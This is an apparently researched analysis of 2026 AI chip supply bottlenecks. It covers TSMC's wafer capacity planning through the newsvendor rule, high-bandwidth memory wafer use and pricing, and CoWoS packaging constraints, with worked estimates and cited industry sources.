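Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth about demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that each chief executive has to be aggressive, so TSMC must make its own judgement. Nvidia, AMD and Google's chip partners compete for some of the same data centres, and each can honestly forecast orders that only one of them will win. A foundry that built enough capacity to meet every forecast would have too much, even if AI spending grew exactly as expected. To guard against this, TSMC checks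 the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own staff to inspect construction and power supplies at sites in the United States.

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January, Ben Thompson agrees that TSMC invested too little to meet today's demand, but he thinks it acted rationally. Almost all of a foundry's costs come from its factories and machines, and those costs continue when orders stop. TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, and may have to lower its prices for years, while the cloud companies lose much of the revenue if it builds too little. Thompson concludes that TSMC has shifted its risk to its customers, and that only the threat of losing them to a competitor would make it invest more.

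#### How much capacity is worth building?

A standard result in economics, the newsvendor rule, makes Thompson's argument more precise. A newspaper seller has to buy papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs the seller a profit, and each paper too many costs what the seller paid for it. The best quantity $Q$ satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le Q) = \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_e}$$

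where $C_s$ is the cost of being one unit short and $C_e$ is the cost of having one unit too many. The left side is the chance that $Q$ is enough. As long as that chance is below the fraction on the right, one more unit will on average bring in more than it costs.

Suppose that a wafer sells for 100 and earns a gross profit of 60, close to TSMC's gross margin in 2025. The other 40 pays for the factory, whether or not anyone orders the wafer. Suppose also that the forecast of demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100,000 wafers a month and a standard deviation of 20,000. Apart from the margin, all these numbers are invented:

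| What a missing wafer costs | $C_s$ | $C_e$ | Target chance of meeting demand | Capacity to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's profit on it | 60 | 40 | 60% | 105,000 |
| The same, but half the unmet orders come back later | 30 | 40 | 43% | 96,000 |
| TSMC's profit, plus two more years of it because the customer leaves | 180 | 40 | 82% | 118,000 |
| TSMC's profit, plus 300 of lost profit for its customers | 360 | 40 | 90% | 126,000 |

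If TSMC considers only its own profit and loses every order it cannot fill, it should build slightly more than the average forecast. But TSMC has almost no competition, so many customers will wait, and its most profitable capacity then falls below the average forecast. Price cuts have a similar effect. If they doubled the cost of a surplus wafer to 80, the target would also be 43%. In this example, counting customers' losses as well would justify 20–30% more capacity than TSMC would choose for itself.

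The third row shows why Thompson emphasizes competition. A shortage costs TSMC much more when a customer who cannot get wafers is likely to leave for good. Thompson doesn't consider that customers could also agree to pay for capacity whether or not they use it, which would lower TSMC's cost of a surplus.

The rule doesn't show whether TSMC's forecast was accurate, because a cautious company with an accurate forecast would have been short of wafers in 2026, and so would a bolder company that had misjudged demand. Thompson's explanation differs from that of Chiam and colleagues on this point.

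#### What the evidence supports

Some of TSMC's statements support Thompson. In January, when Huang listed the reasons for the company's high profits, he put high use of its factories first and attributed it to strong demand and TSMC's "disciplined approach to capacity planning". Having too little capacity therefore does TSMC little harm and may even be profitable.

Thompson's claim about the cost to customers is harder to establish. He quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who said that demand for their AI services exceeded supply. None of them mentions TSMC in the quotations, and the Google executive also refers to building data centres. Chiam and colleagues write that packaging and electricity were among the main limits in the earlier years of the boom. A lack of wafers therefore probably did not cause all of the revenue losses that cloud companies had suffered by January.

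Events since January partly test his prediction that only competition would make TSMC invest more. In July the company raised its 2026 budget from about a third above 2025's level to about half above it. Wei attributed the change mainly to rising demand and pressure from customers, and then to higher tool prices, which means part of the increase will not buy extra capacity. He did not mention competitors in that answer, and in April he had denied that they played any part in TSMC's capacity planning. But when another analyst asked about competition on the July call, he said TSMC considered it "every time". By October he was telling investors that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

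The higher budget fits the forecasting explanation better. TSMC drew up its January plan after Wei had spent months questioning customers, but had to raise it six months later because demand had grown. In October, Wei said that customers were still raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

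## High-bandwidth memory as a second shortage

Producing more AI accelerators in 2026 would have required more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as more 3nm wafers from TSMC, and both were scarce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that HBM was absorbing most of the new DRAM capacity, and they expected memory to become the next big constraint on AI chips.

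### How HBM is made

A DRAM die stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. In a personal computer, these dies lie flat on a memory module a few centimetres from the processor, and the module exchanges data over 64 wires. An accelerator running a large AI model must repeatedly read hundreds of gigabytes, so 64 wires would leave its arithmetic circuits idle most of the time. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has many more data connections, with 1,024 in HBM3E and 2,048 in the next generation, HBM4.

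To build a stack, the memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer much as usual, but also etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. It fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until less than a tenth of the original thickness remains, which exposes the copper. The filled holes then run through the silicon as vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The maker cuts out the dies, discards the ones that fail testing, and bonds eight or twelve good ones on top of each other so that their vias line up. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the accelerator. TSMC or another packaging company later mounts the stack beside the accelerator.

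### Why it takes so many wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimated that HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to reach nearly four with HBM4 and rise further with its successor, HBM4E. Micron executive Manish Bhatia similarly put the ratio at more than three and rising, according to S&P Global (2026).

The ratio depends on how many bits fit on the silicon and how much of that silicon ends up in a product that works:

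$$r = a \times \frac{Y_{\text{DRAM}}}{Y_{\text{HBM}}}$$

Here $a$ is the area an HBM die needs per bit, relative to an ordinary die, and each $Y$ is the share of dies that reach a customer. The vias and the circuits that drive the extra connections take up space, so $a$ is well above 1. $Y_{\text{HBM}}$ is low because stacking adds new ways to fail, and a single bad bond can waste a stack of twelve good dies. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of twelve-die stacks work, but if that rate falls to 97%, only 69% do.

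The makers don't publish these numbers, but an example shows how they could produce a ratio of three. If an HBM die needs twice the area per bit, and 60% of HBM dies reach customers compared with 90% of ordinary ones, then $r$ = 2 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 3. HBM4 has twice as many connections as HBM3E and is harder to make. Raising $a$ to 2.4 and lowering the HBM yield to 54% gives a ratio of four.

#### The speed Nvidia asked for

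The industry standard for HBM4 specifies 8 gigabits per second on each connection. Nvidia wanted about 11, but Chiam and colleagues said memory makers were struggling to reach that speed at acceptable yields. At 11 gigabits per second, a stack's 2,048 connections together deliver 2,816 gigabytes per second. The eight stacks on a Rubin GPU then deliver about 22.5 terabytes per second, compared with 16.4 at the standard speed.

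At 11 gigabits per second, a connection has 91 trillionths of a second to read each bit, compared with 125 at 8 gigabits per second. All 2,048 connections have to meet this timing inside a hot stack of thinned dies. A customer who needs 11 gigabits per second can't use a stack that runs perfectly at only 9, so a higher speed target reduces the usable supply even if the factory's defect rate doesn't rise.

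Chiam and colleagues thought SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to the target than Micron. Micron's Bhatia was more positive, saying that its HBM4 shipments for Nvidia's Rubin systems had begun in March, that output was growing about twice as fast as it had for the twelve-layer version of HBM3E, and that yields were ahead of expectations. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Micron could have been shipping small quantities or slower parts. Nvidia may also have relaxed its demands later. In October, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) relayed media reports that Nvidia had quietly lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4.

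### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. The public part of their article does not state total DRAM demand, but it can be calculated. They found that halving shipments of consumer devices would free 55.39 billion gigabits of memory, or roughly 14% of all DRAM demand in 2026, so total demand was about 55.39 / 0.14 = 396 billion gigabits. A 25% cut would free 27.69 billion gigabits, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, so HBM demand was about 27.69 / 0.8 = 34.6 billion gigabits. HBM's share was therefore 34.6 / 396, or about 9%.

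Its share of the wafers is much larger. If $h$ is HBM's share of the bits and each HBM bit takes $r$ times as much wafer as an ordinary one, its share of the wafers is

$$w = \frac{rh}{rh + (1 - h)}$$

With the unrounded $h$ of 0.087, this gives 22% when $r$ is three and 28% when $r$ is four.

Later figures from TrendForce support the estimate of HBM demand. At a Goldman Sachs webinar in October, a TrendForce analyst forecast that HBM revenue would grow by more than 230% in 2027 and pass $200 billion, which implies 2026 revenue of around $61 billion. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives the firm's average price for 2026 as $1.67 per gigabit. Dividing the 2026 revenue by this price gives 36 billion gigabits, within 5% of the estimate above.

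A Samsung executive said in September that HBM took about 20% of DRAM makers' wafer capacity and would take nearly 30% in 2027, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). The 20% is a little lower than the calculation suggests. TrendForce put HBM4 at 31% of HBM shipments in 2026, which makes the average ratio about 3.3 and the wafer share 24%. The makers may need slightly fewer wafers per bit than Chiam and colleagues thought, or they may have supplied less HBM than customers wanted.

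The executive's figure for 2027 fits better. TrendForce's revenue and price forecasts together imply that HBM volume will grow by about 49%, and SK Hynix expects the whole DRAM market to grow by around 25%. HBM would then make up 10.4% of DRAM bits. With HBM4 at about half of HBM shipments, HBM would need an average of 3.5 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, which would give it 29% of DRAM wafers.

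### When ordinary memory became more profitable

For most of the AI boom, memory makers earned higher margins on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, so they had good reason to move wafers to HBM. In October 2025, SK Hynix told investors that HBM margins were still higher but that rising DRAM prices had narrowed the gap, according to *SK Hynix Inc*, Alpha Spread's summary of the company's call. By March, Chiam and colleagues wrote, margins on DDR, the ordinary DRAM in computers and servers, had come close to those on contracted HBM or even passed them.

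The timing of the contracts explains much of the change. HBM customers agree prices and quantities with the makers up to a year in advance. By December 2025, Micron had settled both for all its 2026 HBM output. Ordinary DRAM prices change much more often, and they soared after those contracts were signed, while HBM buyers kept paying the old price. The brokerage Sinolink Securities, cited by 金融界, said in September that HBM outside long-term contracts cost four to five times the contract price. That multiple suggests how cheap the old contracts had become, but it is a poor guide to what a large buyer would pay, because very little HBM is sold outside such contracts.

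A wafer used for HBM yields about a third as many bits as one used for ordinary DRAM, so each HBM bit has to sell for about three times as much to bring in the same revenue. With an average HBM price of $1.67 per gigabit and a ratio of 3.3, ordinary DRAM matches HBM's revenue per wafer at about 51 cents per gigabit, or $8 for a common 16-gigabit chip. If ordinary DRAM sells for more than that, HBM brings in less money per wafer, even before subtracting the cost of stacking it.

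Chiam and colleagues compared margins, though, and a company short of wafers should care about profit per wafer, which can differ even when margins are equal. Suppose an ordinary DRAM wafer costs 100 to make and an HBM wafer costs 150, including stacking. At a 70% margin on both, the ordinary wafer earns 233 in profit and the HBM wafer earns 350. Ordinary DRAM would need a margin of about 78% to match that profit. At these costs, equal margins in March would not have made switching to ordinary memory worthwhile.

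Ordinary DRAM probably passed that point later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* shows how far prices rose. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) reported in July that high DDR5 prices also gave SK Hynix leverage to charge more for HBM4, since a maker that can sell its wafers profitably elsewhere has little reason to offer HBM cheaply.

The makers did not abandon HBM, partly because they had contracts to fulfil. SK Hynix had said in 2025 that it would not chase short-term changes in margins. But Chiam and colleagues expected that customers who wanted additional HBM would have to pay more than the contract price, and that this would show up in the 2027 negotiations.

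### Would weaker demand for phones and computers help?

Memory makers could also make more HBM if people bought fewer phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues worked out how much DRAM three different falls in consumer shipments would release. The last two columns below convert the released memory into HBM, assuming three to four ordinary bits for each HBM bit:

| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM released (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 HBM demand |
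|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | about 3% | 2.8–3.7 | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | about 7% | 6.9–9.2 | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55.4 | about 14% | 13.8–18.5 | 40–53% |

If weak phone sales led to a 25% cut, the wafers released would add only a fifth to a quarter to the supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues point out that the cut would release memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand, but that figure counts bits, and the same wafers yield far fewer bits when they are used to make HBM.

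They expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15% and thought this was too little to change the market. Samsung had already spoken several times about weak consumer demand, and they believed memory makers' plans for the year allowed for a fall of that size. If so, the makers had already reassigned the wafers it would free, and only a deeper fall would free more.

Servers could also use whatever memory consumers gave up. Each Vera CPU in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. A full rack holds about 55 terabytes of ordinary memory and about 21 terabytes of HBM, so a company that buys more racks increases demand for both kinds of memory, which compete for wafers. Chiam and colleagues also expected cloud companies to replace many ageing servers over the following years.

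### How memory limits the use of TSMC's wafers

A Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, and its two compute dies from TSMC are useless without it. Chiam and colleagues expected 0.7 million more GPUs in the extreme case where a quarter of phone makers' 3nm wafers went to Nvidia. Those GPUs would need 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM, or about 5% of demand in 2026. If the same wafers made 1.6 million GPUs, as the earlier die counts suggest they might, Nvidia would need 3.7 billion gigabits, or nearly 11% of demand.

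At HBM4's ratio of four to one, a 10% fall in consumer shipments could free enough wafer area to supply the smaller amount but not the larger one. In practice it would probably supply less, because the makers had already planned for the fall and would also need spare stacking lines and a high enough price. These figures make it at least plausible that Nvidia cut its wafer plans for Rubin because HBM4 was short, as the Commercial Times reported in March.

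HBM can also add to demand for TSMC's wafers through the base die. Memory makers used to produce base dies on their own DRAM processes, but a logic process makes the circuits faster and more efficient. SK Hynix chose TSMC to make its HBM4 base dies, while Samsung makes its own on a 4nm process. Some base dies compete with accelerators for TSMC's 3nm capacity, as Wei confirmed in April when he listed the uses of 3nm, but TSMC also offers base dies on older processes.

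The effect could become large if many designs move to 3nm. If a base die measures 120 mm², a flawless wafer would hold 528, enough for 66 GPUs with eight stacks each. The same wafer provides compute dies for 32 Rubin GPUs. Moving every base die to 3nm would raise the number of wafers needed for a GPU's compute and base dies by almost half. With 0.10 flaws per square centimetre, the increase is closer to a quarter, because flaws ruin a smaller share of small dies.

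#### Shorter stacks

Designers of GPUs and other AI chips were considering eight-layer HBM stacks instead of twelve-layer ones to stretch the limited supply and cut costs, according to TrendForce, as reported in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). The DRAM dies in two twelve-layer stacks can make three eight-layer ones, so the same output supports 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. TrendForce expected eight-layer HBM4 to overtake the twelve-layer version in the second half of 2027.

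Shorter stacks save DRAM but need 50% more base dies for the same number of gigabits. TrendForce expected eight-layer stacks to have a 10–20% higher price per gigabit for this reason, though its analyst at the October webinar put the difference at 5–10%. If TSMC makes the base dies, shorter stacks shift some of the demand for capacity from the memory makers back to TSMC.

SK Hynix told investors in October that shorter stacks meant stronger demand, not weaker as they had feared, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company's explanation makes sense, but its measure of demand, like the forecasts TSMC receives, may count some needs twice. Customers may also ask for twice what they need if they expect to get half of what they request.

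SK Hynix also pointed out that HBM4E dies hold more data. If each holds 32 gigabits instead of HBM4's 24, an eight-layer stack stores 256 gigabits, only 11% less than a twelve-layer HBM4 stack. But Samsung warned that HBM4E dies are larger and need more metal wiring, so going from twelve dies to eight will reduce wafer use by less than a third.

### Supply and prices by late 2026

HBM4 production grew quickly in the second half of the year. All three makers reported results between the end of September and the end of October:

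| | Progress on HBM4 | HBM for 2027 | Operating margin, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Yield above plan; expected to outsell HBM3E in the fourth quarter | Prices and volumes agreed | 80% |
| Samsung (chip division) | About 60% of HBM sales in the third quarter | Sold out at its target prices | 72% |
| Micron | Shipping for Rubin since March | Most of it contracted, at much higher prices | 81% |

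Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled from the second quarter to the third, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in total HBM revenue. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported that SK Hynix's new M15X plant would reach full capacity by the end of the year. At least these two companies, then, were producing HBM4 in large volumes despite the yield problems of March.

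The negotiations for 2027 went much as Chiam and colleagues had predicted. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected prices to more than double. By November, TrendForce forecast an average of $3.70 per gigabit, up 122% from 2026. It expected HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, depending on the customer and the maker, compared with at least $2.05 in 2026. At those prices, the memory on one Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, up from about $4,700 at the 2026 minimum price.

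These prices largely restore the financial incentive to make HBM. At $3.70 and a ratio of 3.5, ordinary DRAM would have to sell for about $1.06 per gigabit, twice the 2026 figure, to match HBM's revenue per wafer. SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would shrink significantly, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. Micron expected the same, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. Both companies spoke of narrowing the gap, which suggests that ordinary DRAM was still more profitable in the autumn and might remain slightly more profitable in 2027.

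Ordinary DRAM prices were also still rising, though more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over 2027.

TrendForce's forecasts for memory spending and AI chip shipments are hard to reconcile. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rose by another 50%. For every $100 they spent in 2026, $53 would go to everything except memory. In 2027 that $100 would become $150, but only $48 would be left for processors, buildings and power equipment, about 9% less than the year before. Yet in November TrendForce expected shipments of AI chips to rise by 54%. The 68% estimate is probably too high, even if memory does take a much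 larger share of these budgets than before.

#### How long the memory makers expect the shortage to last

Memory makers face many of the same delays as TSMC. TrendForce's analyst expected little effective growth in DRAM capacity before 2028, because the makers lacked cleanroom space and faced long waits for equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix could each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2027, but most of Samsung's addition would go to HBM. TrendForce expected the two companies' combined TSV capacity to grow 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027. Micron is building an HBM assembly and test plant in Singapore. Its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) says the plant is scheduled to begin contributing to supply in 2027.

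Samsung expected memory to remain tight in 2028, and SK Hynix expected the shortage to last through 2030. Micron said supply would tighten further in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). All three companies profit when customers believe the shortage will last and sign long contracts. SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that claim includes orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

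Customers have nevertheless backed their requests with money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Micron had signed sixteen five-year agreements that require customers to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. It also reported that Micron had secured $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit. The contracts set a minimum and a maximum price. Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because it agreed to buy memory over several years. Deposits and binding volumes are much better evidence of demand than requests, and they reduce a memory maker's potential losses from building too much.

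## Advanced packaging

CoWoS, TSMC's main method of joining compute dies and HBM in one package, was the tightest part of the supply chain in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis thought the packaging shortage was easing, but in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that it was still limiting his customers' growth.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. A factory first makes a silicon wafer that carries layers of fine copper wiring and vertical connections through the silicon. Each section of this wafer will become an interposer, the base that links the chips in one package. Machines then bond tested compute dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the wafer through thousands of tiny metal bumps. They cut the wafer into units and mount each one on a substrate, a larger base with coarser wiring that connects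 to the circuit board.

A Rubin GPU needs an interposer because its eight HBM4 stacks have more than 16,000 data connections in total, too many for the coarse wires of an ordinary substrate. The interposer's wires are still far wider than those on a 3nm chip, so a factory can make it with old equipment, and making more interposers does not use TSMC's 3nm capacity. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes interposers as a growing market for factories with such equipment.

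This version, with a single piece of silicon under all the chips, is called CoWoS-S. A large sheet of silicon is fragile, so TSMC also offers CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges where chips need dense wiring and a cheaper material everywhere else.

#### Larger packages

The industry measures interposers in reticles, each the area of the largest printable die (26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm²). Wei said in October that TSMC was producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张's transcript.

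The number of interposers on a wafer falls faster than their size grows, because large rectangles fit badly into a circle. The table assumes square interposers and an unusable margin of 3 mm around the wafer. The last column shows how many would fit on a square panel 310 mm wide with the same margin:

| Interposer size | Area | Interposers per wafer | Total reticles per wafer | Interposers per panel |
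|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reticles | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 60 | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 42 | 4 |

Increasing the package size from five reticles to nine adds 80% to its area but cuts the number that fit on a wafer by 58%. A packaging line processing the same number of wafers therefore has a quarter less room for chips. These figures assume square interposers. Real ones are not exactly square, so the true counts will differ a little.

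CoPoS, TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, uses panels instead of wafers. One example panel has 36% more area than a wafer but holds 80% more nine-reticle interposers. TSMC was speeding up work on CoPoS by the end of June, according to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026), but the technology is unlikely to relieve the present shortage. Wei said in July that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably CoPoS, needed about another year to mature, while *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) places CoPoS in the 2030s.

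### Why packaging ran short first

Before ChatGPT, few products needed HBM, so TSMC had few CoWoS lines. It had many more of the 5nm lines that made accelerators, and these had spare capacity. When accelerator orders jumped in 2023, TSMC could make the dies but not package them all. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet only about 80% of customers' CoWoS needs.

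TSMC then expanded packaging quickly. It told its 2026 technology symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by an average of 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. At that rate, capacity in 2026 would be 10.5 times that of 2022. TSMC expected its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to grow 11-fold over the same four years. The similar growth suggests that TSMC was expanding wafer output and packaging together, though these figures don't show how many orders it turned away.

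### Did wafers or packaging set the limit in 2026?

Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing" in March and considered wafers the main bottleneck. They argued that TSMC planned its packaging around the supply of 3nm wafers, since packaging lines without dies would waste money. That was a change from October 2025, when TSMC described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

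Reports from the summer were less optimistic. On 7 July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described both advanced wafers and CoWoS as tight. On TSMC's 16 July earnings call, Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Later in the call he said packaging was still in shortage and "the gap is bigger", apparently meaning bigger than for wafers. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed all three as short.

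Wei was answering questions about Intel's competing packaging method, and a chief executive who may be losing orders has some reason to say he lacked the capacity to fill them. But he was speaking for TSMC, which knows its own capacity, while Chiam and colleagues were working from an outside model.

#### Two shortages at once

Some of the disagreement is about what "short" means. Customers can want more wafers and more packaging than TSMC can provide, so that both are short, but only one of them limits how many accelerators it can finish. Leaving memory aside, the output of a single product is

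$$N = \min(gW,\; pC)$$

where $W$ is the number of processor wafers, $g$ is the number of accelerators that the good dies from one wafer can make, $C$ is the number of CoWoS wafers and $p$ is the number of packages on each. If $gW$ is smaller, wafers set the limit, and extra packaging adds nothing.

Better yields on N3 can create a packaging shortage even if TSMC starts no extra wafers. Rubin, for example, has two compute dies of 800 mm² each and eight memory stacks of about 120 mm² each. Together they cover about 2,560 mm², or three reticles, before counting the smaller chiplets and the gaps between chips. If the interposer measures four reticles, a CoWoS wafer holds 14 GPUs. With 0.10 flaws per square centimetre, 29 of the 64 compute dies on an N3 wafer are flawless, enough for 14 GPUs, so each N3 wafer needs one CoWoS wafer. But if spare circuits allow Nvidia to use 50 of the 64 dies,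 the same N3 wafer makes 25 GPUs and needs 1.8 CoWoS wafers.

#### What changed between March and July

The simplest explanation is that TSMC got more 3nm wafers out of its existing factories than Chiam and colleagues had expected. A packaging plan based on a lower wafer forecast would have provided too little capacity for the additional dies. The timing fits this explanation, since a wafer takes about three months to finish, but TSMC has not published the forecasts that would confirm it.

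TSMC also uses CoWoS to package dies made on nodes other than 3nm, including those of Blackwell and the compute dies of AMD's MI400, so CoWoS capacity matched only to the supply of 3nm wafers would be too small. Processors for AI agents may increase demand further. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported that Morgan Stanley expected these processors to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share.

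Different customers can also face different limits in the same month. One may have plenty of wafers but too little CoWoS packaging, while another has enough packaging but too few 3nm wafers. Nvidia and Apple dominated both packaging and wafers, according to Chen's sources, so the mismatch may have been worst for smaller customers. Wei told investors that the bottleneck was sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging and testing, and that TSMC moved money to wherever the bottleneck was.

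Packaging is useless without wafers, as Chiam and colleagues rightly say, but TSMC has to order both before it knows exactly how many good dies it will have. Packaging and testing, together with masks and some other items, take only 10–20% of its capital budget, or $6–12.8 billion in 2026. The newsvendor rule therefore favours some spare packaging, because an idle packaging line costs relatively little, while a shortage holds up much more expensive wafers.

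#### What would settle it

The best evidence would be a count of finished dies waiting for packaging, which would grow if packaging were the bottleneck. If wafers were the bottleneck, packaging lines would stand idle. TSMC publishes neither the count nor the utilization of its packaging lines. Its total inventory rose from 80 to 87 days of sales in the second quarter. A growing backlog of dies would have that effect, but Huang attributed the increase mainly to the start of 2nm production. Inventory was back down to 82 days by the end of September.

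Customers' behaviour is more informative. A company that lacks wafers gains nothing by finding another packaging supplier, so a rush to outside suppliers for current products would suggest that packaging is limiting supply. Choosing an outside supplier for a product planned for 2027 or later is weaker evidence, because the customer may prefer that supplier's price or technology.

Packaging prices rising faster than wafer prices would suggest that packaging is the scarcer of the two. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed the increase, and the report cited higher demand and longer waits for equipment, which also affect wafers.

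A shortage of packaging capacity probably held back some customers by the middle of 2026, even if it had been easing in March. Wafers were also still short. 郑 reports that in October Wei described the gap between wafer supply and demand as still large.

### Planned capacity

TSMC gives growth rates for CoWoS but no monthly totals, so the figures below come from the press:

| Date of report | Source | CoWoS wafers a month |
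|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Tom's Hardware | More than 40,000 at the AP8 plant alone by late 2026 |
| July 2026 | Chen | At least 200,000 in 2027 |
| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028 |

Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributed the July figure to "market chatter". AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarises a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews. The numbers are at least compatible with TSMC's own growth rate, since 80% growth from 130,000 wafers gives 234,000. They also imply much slower growth in 2028. Because packages are getting larger, output of finished accelerators could grow more slowly than wafer output.

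TSMC can add packaging capacity much faster than 3nm wafer capacity. It converted AP8 from an old display factory. In July Chen put the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, and TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. Machines ordered in mid-July would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, too late to help in 2026 but years before a new wafer factory could reach full output. If AI demand stays high, wafers are therefore more likely than packaging to be the long-term limit on chip supply.

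According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, almost every package from existing lines already works, so even perfect yields would add only about 2% to output.

TSMC has also hired GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips on older processes, to supply interposers. The five-year deal is worth $2 billion, and production in New York state will begin to grow in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos chipgyártási alkut kötött a GF és a TSMC* (2026) says the interposers are for CoWoS-S. The deal will not ease the current shortage, but TSMC evidently expects to need more interposers in 2028 than it wants to make itself.

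### Packaging by other companies

Customers can also take TSMC's dies to companies that specialise in assembling and testing chips for others, such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. Chiam and colleagues note that these companies have already done CoWoS work, and that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 GPUs meant for China. By July, such companies were expanding while TSMC's own lines remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and large cloud companies were also turning to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older chips.

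Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), uses small silicon bridges instead of a full-sized interposer. Intel sets them into the substrate only where two chips meet. Many bridges fit on a wafer, so a larger package does not waste space at the wafer's edge as a larger interposer does. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help supply power to HBM.

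Interest in Intel's EMIB packaging grew during 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues said Amazon and Google were adopting it to different degrees for their Trainium and TPU chips. Google then reportedly chose EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, code-named Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). On 18 November, Intel (2026) announced a wider partnership with Microsoft that includes advanced packaging. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) describes Microsoft as the first company to commit publicly to EMIB.

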